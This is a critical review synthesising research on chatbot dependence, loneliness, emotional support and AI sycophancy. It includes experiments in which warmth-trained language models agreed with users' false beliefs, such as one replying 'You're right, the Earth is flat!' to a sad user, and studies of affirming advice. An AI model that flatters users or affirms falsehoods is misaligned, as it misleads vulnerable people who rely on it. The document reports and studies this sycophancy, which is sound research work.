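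### Why these surveys cannot show what came first

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 publications on reliance on chatbots and attachment to them. Many linked heavier or more dependent use to loneliness, social anxiety, depressive symptoms or low self-esteem. Only 22 reported original findings about users rather than developing a questionnaire or discussing concepts. Yan judged the evidence about the direction of cause and effect to be weak in 16 of these and moderate in the other 6, mainly because most researchers had surveyed people only once.

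In the student survey, Li and colleagues arranged their measures in a sequence in which loneliness leads to social anxiety, social anxiety weakens self-control, and weaker self-control leads to problematic use. But chatbot use could also cause loneliness, for example if a student stays up late talking to a chatbot and sleeps through lunch with classmates. Both sequences could produce the same correlations, and the researchers say they cannot tell from their survey which is correct.

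Yan worked alone, left out preprints and did not keep complete search records, so the review may have missed relevant studies. Its criticism of one-off surveys does not depend on including every study.

Yan also questions what "dependence" means, because researchers use the word for at least three things. A questionnaire about attachment might identify someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening because she enjoys it, one about reliance might identify someone who asks it to draft all his emails, and one about loss of control might identify someone who misses work because she cannot stop chatting. Research on "AI dependence" could include all three people, although only the third clearly has a problem.

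Li and colleagues used a questionnaire that was originally about Facebook addiction. Other researchers had replaced "Facebook" with "social media" and then with "conversational AI" (CAI). One item is "I spend a lot of time thinking about CAI", which a student writing a dissertation about chatbots might well agree with. Even a high score on the whole questionnaire would not show whether someone used chatbots compulsively for company or for homework.

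### Using a chatbot in a bad moment

These surveys mostly measured lasting conditions, but people also turn to chatbots during temporary distress. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and had them keep a diary for two weeks. Twenty-two described having difficult feelings before a conversation, such as anxiety about exams or distress over a conflict, and feeling better during or after it.

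This pattern could teach people to come back whenever they feel bad. However, participants wrote entries only after using a chatbot for emotional support, so we would expect them to have felt bad beforehand. The diaries don't cover times when they felt just as bad but called a friend, or did nothing and felt better by morning.

Affirmation was only part of what the study's 24 participants valued. All of them mentioned convenience and useful, personalised information, and 17 mentioned safety from judgment or from having their secrets passed on. Some said they felt validated, and one described AI as "much more positive than anyone else in my life". Half worried about sycophancy, addiction or isolation. The study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so it probably left out some of the most vulnerable users.

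### How researchers trained chatbots to sound warm

People often soften the truth for a friend who is struggling, and chatbots may learn this habit from human writing. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a chatbot sound warmer also makes it less accurate, especially with people who sound sad. All three researchers also worked on the three-week trial of affirming advice.

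They used GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-2.5, and followed the same procedure with each:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the rewritten replies.
4. They put the same questions to the original model and the warm version, and compared how often each was wrong.

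The researchers took questions from four existing tests. They used 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and MedQA (medicine), and all 125 from Disinfo, which tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was an estimated 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since none of these averages reaches 10.

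### What changed when users sounded sad

The researchers then added statements to the questions. One example message began "I'm feeling down about everything lately", asked whether the Earth is flat and ended "I think the Earth is flat." An original model replied that the Earth is a sphere. A warm model said it was sorry the user felt that way and added, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

That message combines an emotion, a question and a false belief. The researchers added or removed each part to see which ones widened the gap between the warm and original models.

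| Content of the message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with happiness, sadness or anger (average) | 8.9 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Suppose an original model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, whether or not users say they are sad. These averages suggest that its warm version would get about 27 wrong when users only ask the question, and about 32 wrong when they also say they are sad. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap between the two models, so emotion in general does not explain the result.

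These figures compare warm models with original ones, so they don't show whether an ordinary chatbot agrees more with a sad user than with a calm one. The 11.9-point figure also apparently comes from questions in which the user stated no false belief, so some of those errors would be plain mistakes rather than agreement with the user. When the user did state a false belief, adding an emotion widened the gap between warm and original models by only about one more point.

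Even so, warmth did the most damage in the sadness condition, and developers of companion apps have good reason to make their products sound warm. Volpato and colleagues cite a study in which Claude rarely challenged people who sought emotional support from it, except for safety reasons such as discouraging self-harm. That finding fits the same concern, but it doesn't show that distress made Claude more agreeable, because there is no comparison with calmer conversations.

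### Whether warmth has to mean agreement

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

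The cold models are good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors. But the researchers' definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. If the rewritten replies included "you're right to feel that way" hundreds of times, a model could learn to agree with users more generally. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot trained to be kind and frank would make as many mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but did not test this.

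The researchers also told three of the original models to be warmer, without retraining them. This had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining did, but when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model. Choosing a friendlier style in products such as ChatGPT may therefore bring some extra agreement, although all five models date from 2024 and newer ones may handle the instruction better.

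Factual questions are also only a stand-in for emotional support. The researchers chose them because anyone can check the answers. They report early evidence that warm models also affirm people too much when giving personal advice, and acknowledge that messages combining sadness with a factual question may be rare. The experiment applies most directly to someone who is frightened about a symptom and has already decided what it means.

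### Whether vulnerable people respond more to affirmation

Both of the main research projects on affirming advice tested whether affirmation affected some people more than others, and found few differences.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographics, personality and attitudes to AI changed the effects of affirming replies. Most did not change the effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair a relationship. In one experiment, affirmation did more to make people feel they were right if they had positive attitudes to AI. In another, it had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective, though being persuaded may itself have made the adviser seem objective. No trait significantly changed how much affirmation increased people's trust in the replies or their desire to return to the source.

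Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", and their results suggest that people don't need an unusual personality to be swayed by a chatbot that takes their side. But personality and attitudes to AI don't directly measure loneliness or social anxiety, so these tests are only weak evidence about vulnerability.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closer, because it measured the strength of people's social networks. In the three-week trial, people with weaker networks did not respond differently on any of the primary outcomes, which included the inclination to seek advice from the chatbot. Agreeableness and earlier trust in AI advice made no significant difference either. In the single-conversation study of expected effort, people's closeness to the friend or relative they had named didn't matter.

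The researchers preregistered these tests, but a trial large enough to find an average effect can easily miss a difference between groups. The three-week trial had about 340 people in each condition. Suppose half had weak social ties and half had strong ones, and affirmation shifted the inclination to seek advice from the chatbot by d = 0.30 among those with weak ties and d = 0.08 among those with strong ties. The average would be the d = 0.19 that the researchers found, even though the effect would be almost four times as large among people with weak ties as among those with strong ties.

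Each half would provide about 170 people per condition. The standard error of each effect would be roughly √(2/170), or 0.11, and the standard error of the difference between the two effects would be √2 times that, or 0.15. To be statistically significant, the observed difference would have to be about twice its standard error, or 0.30. The true difference is 0.22 on these assumptions, so the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The results are therefore evidence against a very large difference between people with weak and strong ties, but not against a moderate one.

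The paper also lists moderator results for only three of the five studies. It lists none for the study that measured appeal most directly, in which 54.6% of people picked the affirming chatbot over two alternatives.

### Equal responses and unequal exposure

Vulnerable people could be more affected overall even if each affirming reply influenced everyone equally. Suppose a lonely man has twenty personal conversations with a chatbot in a month and his sociable sister has five. If the chatbot wrongly takes the user's side in a quarter of them, this happens to him five times and to her about once. He may also have nobody to give him a second opinion.

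*Self-Expansion Through AI* cites research indicating that the link between heavy, emotionally dependent use and worse loneliness may be strongest among people who lack human support. This doesn't contradict the moderator results, because participants in the three-week trial all had the same number of conversations. The trial couldn't show what happens when lonely people choose to have many more.

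### Distressed users who value agreement

Some users say that agreement helped them because they were in distress. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The people who appreciated ChatGPT's affirming style often described trauma, difficult relationships, low self-esteem or a lack of supportive people. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse, manage self-criticism or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

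One commenter, who claimed to work in mental health, defended GPT-4o for telling struggling people that asking for help had taken courage. Such affirmation isn't necessarily sycophantic, because it may well be true. Someone who has blamed herself for years for a partner's violence might need to hear plainly that it wasn't her fault. A chatbot trained to withhold judgment would be less useful to her than one that told her this with good reason.

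Other vulnerable users had the opposite experience. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied figures about illnesses whenever asked, which kept the anxiety going. Another started a project because of ChatGPT's praise, then lost all motivation after realising that it praised everything. Noshin and colleagues also found warnings that users with poor mental health or little support were most likely to become addicted to validation, though many of the people who gave these warnings were describing others rather than themselves.

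Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. They counted posts by matching them against word lists, which can easily misread sarcasm. The period also included August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and people who valued its style had a reason to defend it in public.

These accounts show that agreement matters a great deal to some distressed people, but not that it matters more to them than to others, because contented people who enjoy a compliment from ChatGPT have little reason to write about it. Trials can also miss such users because they average results across people. If agreement helped one lonely person through a crisis and worsened another's anxiety, the effects could cancel out, and a trial could find no difference between lonely people and everyone else.

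Volpato and colleagues cite a study of people who used AI for social anxiety. Those with severe symptoms trusted the AI because it seemed empathetic and did not judge them. Those with milder symptoms were more put off by its mistakes, poor memory and limited grasp of their situation. This suggests that vulnerability changes what people look for in a chatbot, but empathy and freedom from judgment are not the same as agreement.

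### Testing the effect of a recent rejection

None of the experiments on affirming chatbots described so far made people temporarily vulnerable and then let them choose how much affirmation they wanted. De Gennaro and colleagues made people feel excluded, but they did this to every participant and let no one choose between chatbots. Maner and colleagues compared rejected students with others, but offered them human company. The experiment that let participants choose among three chatbots did not try to change their mood first.

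An experiment could combine these designs by randomly assigning people to write about a recent rejection, a recent failure that involved nobody else, or an ordinary day. Everyone would then talk briefly to an affirming chatbot and a neutral one, both equally sympathetic, and choose which to continue with. Comparing the rejection and failure groups would show whether any effect came from rejection in particular or from feeling bad in general.

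If 55% chose the affirming chatbot after an ordinary day and 65% after a rejection, the researchers would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need many more to find out whether rejection had a stronger effect on people who were already lonely. Rejection could also make people less likely to choose the affirming chatbot, because someone who has just been turned down may want to know what went wrong, as many of Wan and Hwang's interviewees did when they asked a chatbot whether they were at fault.

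## Whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness

A chatbot can appeal to lonely people without making them less lonely. In a paper published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness in first-term students, many of whom have left their old friends and know few new people.

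### Two weeks with a student or a chatbot

The researchers randomly assigned 296 students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes them:

- Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, whom they had met briefly in the laboratory.
- Some texted Sam, a chatbot with instructions to listen actively, validate emotions and show care without sounding judgmental.
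- The rest wrote one sentence about their day.

Students in the first two groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and both groups exchanged an average of eight to ten.

Only the students who texted a person became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% both for those who texted the chatbot, Sam, and for those who wrote a sentence, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The lead author says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had thought AI might help as much as a fellow student.

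The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam, the chatbot, had shown more empathy and engagement than the human partners, so it did not fail for lack of sympathy. Metko reports that negative mood fell in both texting groups compared with the journal group, but positive mood and feelings of isolation improved only among students who texted a person.

Li and colleagues suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students showed far less empathy to Sam than to each other, perhaps because a chatbot has no troubles of its own to ask about. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the students in human pairs exchanged contact details when the experiment ended. Meeting their partners briefly in the laboratory may have helped too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but pairing strangers entirely online would show how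 much the meeting mattered.

With about 100 students per group, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit from Sam, such as d = 0.2. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start. The result may not apply to someone like the 85-year-old widow in Zohar and colleagues' argument, who has no fellow student to text.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

Earlier experiments had suggested that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had online workers rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. The effect sizes in the table compare the same people's ratings before and after.

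| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 lower |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 lower |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 lower |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 lower, not significant |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 higher |

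A chatbot helped about as much as a stranger did. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results were similar when they included these people. They also excluded the 63% of people in the second group who realised that their "human" partner was a chatbot.

In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested what a chatbot has to do to provide this relief. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a version of GPT-4 that acted as a caring companion, a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or a limited program that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

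| Chatbot | Average fall in loneliness (points out of 100) | Feeling heard (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 70.6 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 |
| Limited program | −0.5 (a slight rise, not significant) | 11.5 |

All three were equally convenient, and none was a person who could gossip or take offence. Convenience and low social risk may therefore explain why someone opens a chatbot, but they provided little relief unless people also felt heard. The experiment did not separate sympathy from agreement, so it doesn't show whether the companion had to agree with them.

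### Why the relief may not add up

De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people talk to the companion for 15 minutes every day for a week. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before these conversations and 30.7 afterwards (d = 0.20). They conclude that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week.

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness within each day, but the relief showed little sign of lasting until the next. A control group of 362 people, who only answered questions about loneliness once a day, also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. The researchers suggest that daily check-ins may have felt caring. Their published coefficients imply that the chatbot group's loneliness before each conversation fell at almost the same rate. On the days for which the paper gives averages, the chatbot group was no less lonely before its conversations than the control group.

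This explains how both sets of results can be true. Suppose the woman who missed the promotion has a loneliness score of 37 when she opens ChatGPT each evening and 31 when she closes it, and is back at 37 by the following evening. Measuring her before and after each chat would show a six-point drop every time, but measuring her only at the start and end of two weeks would show no change.

De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt at that moment, while Li and colleagues looked at whether the benefits accumulated. Schoenberger quotes a marketing professor who calls the earlier research good evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". Such relief can still be valuable on a bad night. It could also keep someone coming back to a chatbot that doesn't reduce their loneliness in the long run, because the improvement after each chat is easier to notice than the lack of progress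 over a month.

### A month of personal conversations

A much larger experiment found that regular conversations with AI made people lonelier. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while others carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier and less satisfied with life, had more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often.

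*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. A chatbot that keeps agreeing that a manager was unfair could plausibly do this, but the experiment did not vary how much the AI agreed.

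A trial this large can detect average differences as small as about d = 0.05, so a statistically significant effect may be one that few people would notice. The researchers also assigned the conversations as a daily task. Someone who would rather talk to a friend may feel lonelier after being told to confide in a machine, and Shi and colleagues found that people who wanted an AI listener benefited more from having one. The trial is therefore better evidence against recommending chatbots to everyone as a treatment for loneliness than against their use by someone who finds them comforting.

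The month-long ChatGPT experiment with 981 people had more mixed results. Participants ended it slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk longer.

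The same problem can affect programmes that report success. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who interacted with a chatbot. Such a decline needs a comparison, because people in De Freitas and colleagues' control group became less lonely in a week without talking to anyone.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Most people in these experiments had not gone looking for a companion. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI. About 240 of them donated more than 4,000 chat sessions in total.

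Only 11.8% of survey respondents named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot using words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the donated chats, users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate roleplay in 68.0%. Some of the difference arises because the survey question about main reasons allowed only one answer. Someone who writes a love story with a fictional character might reasonably choose entertainment as their main reason and still describe the character as a partner.

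The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 points lower, apparently on a seven-point scale, than others who used chatbots as intensively. Intensity here means how large a part chatbots played in people's daily lives, which includes more than hours spent chatting.

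The size of this gap depended on how people used the chatbots. The table shows what the published coefficients imply for people one standard deviation below the average, at the average and one standard deviation above it.

| How people used chatbots | Well-being gap when low | Well-being gap when average | Well-being gap when high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to disclose personal matters | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

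The two rows have different explanations. Among people who used chatbots mainly for other purposes, those who used them more intensively had higher well-being. Among those who used them mainly for companionship, well-being was about the same at every intensity, so the gap widened because the first group did better. In the self-disclosure row, the companionship users themselves had lower well-being, by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of extra willingness to disclose.

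The evidence for both patterns is weak, because only about 133 people had named companionship as their main purpose, and neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead. The overall link between companionship and lower well-being was more robust. It appeared with all three measures, including the one based on donated chats.

### People with few friends

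People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and more willing to tell chatbots about personal matters. This fits the compensation theory's account of who seeks company online. The theory also predicts that these people benefit most, so the gap in well-being should shrink or disappear among people with few friends.

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whatever the size of a person's social network (interaction 0.07, p = 0.51). A further test suggested that any difference was too small to matter by the researchers' standard. These results count against the idea that chatbots compensate for a lack of social contacts, and also against the idea that chatbot companionship is especially harmful to isolated people.

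Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* goes further than these results. It says users with limited social networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots, but Zhang and colleagues' survey could not measure change because it asked about well-being only once. It also says intense use among people with small networks was correlated with poor well-being. However, the coefficients in the 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper imply that, for use in general, more intensive use went with higher well-being, and that this link was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 points per standard deviation) than for people with large ones (about 0.14).

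Low well-being could easily cause companionship use. This is more plausible for self-disclosure in particular, because among the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone in a crisis has more to disclose and also scores lower on well-being, just as people who see a doctor every week are usually less healthy than people who don't. Something else, such as a divorce, could also cause both low well-being and companionship use.

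### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for a year. They asked participants four times about their chatbot use and loneliness, and tested whether a change in one predicted a later change in the other.

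| Measure of loneliness | Did feeling lonelier predict more social use of chatbots later? | Did more social use predict feeling lonelier later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which depends on one question. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects involving emotional isolation were small and about the same size. The broader measure is also more stable, so a small effect of chatbot use on it would be harder to detect.

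As in Hu's repeated surveys of students, a third factor could still be responsible, and could even make one thing appear to lead to the other. A man who moves to a new city might start talking to a chatbot in the first month, while everything is still exciting, and become lonely only by the fourth. The survey would record chatbot use before loneliness, although the move caused both. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They also worked on the experiment with first-term students, so the two studies don't come from independent teams.

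In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for time spent with others in person, the link between chatbot engagement and well-being was no longer significant.

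These correlations are what we would expect if chatbots displaced human contact, but the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use, so a shrinking social life could equally have come before the chatbot use. The effect they attribute to displacement is also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. How engaged people were in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

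Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the platform used for recruitment. At the start, those who returned tended to have lower well-being and use chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can fully show what happened to the participants who did not return.

### Giving up AI assistants for two weeks

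Taking AI away from randomly chosen people tests displacement more directly. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services for fourteen days in one group and one day in the control group. The control group gave up AI for a day partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study. The researchers also checked participants' recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone.

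The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05, just short of significance |
| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 |
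| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08, not significant |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58, not significant |

An effect of 0.10 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had kept using AI would be lonelier about 53% of the time. The differences in social contact were somewhat larger, and those in the daily reports grew over the two weeks.

These people had used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the result is relevant to convenience. Suppose the woman who missed the promotion asks ChatGPT to check a presentation instead of asking the man at the next desk. This saves him ten minutes and her some embarrassment, but she doesn't hear that he was turned down last year. She has one fewer conversation that day, even though she wasn't looking to ChatGPT for comfort or hiding from anyone.

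In 7.7% of written answers, participants said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. In 18.8% they described seeking more interaction in general, and in 9.2% they mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives, so AI does not seem to displace human contact for everyone.

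When people gave up ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had had an account for longer, but how many hours a day they normally used it made no difference. If AI mainly displaced human contact by taking up time, the heaviest users should have benefited most from giving it up. The pattern fits better with a gradual loss of the habit of asking other people, though people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

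The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment ended (β = −0.16) among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Those who had given up AI for longer reported still using it less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use. They may have kept up the contacts they made during the experiment.

The French experiment supports the same conclusion. People who added personal AI conversations to their day ate alone more often, and people who gave up AI saw others more. Li and colleagues found no rise in loneliness among the students who texted Sam, but a few messages a day may replace very little human contact, and their study was too small to detect a slight increase.

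Participants in the deactivation experiment knew what they were giving up and could earn an $80 bonus for going two weeks without it. Some may have made a special effort to see people, or expected to feel better and answered accordingly. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. This difference could bias the comparison, although an analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. Nearly one in five of those who finished the fourteen days had used AI at some point during that time, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving it up completely.

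All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on a chatbot for comfort every night might well have refused, and losing it could make them lonelier.
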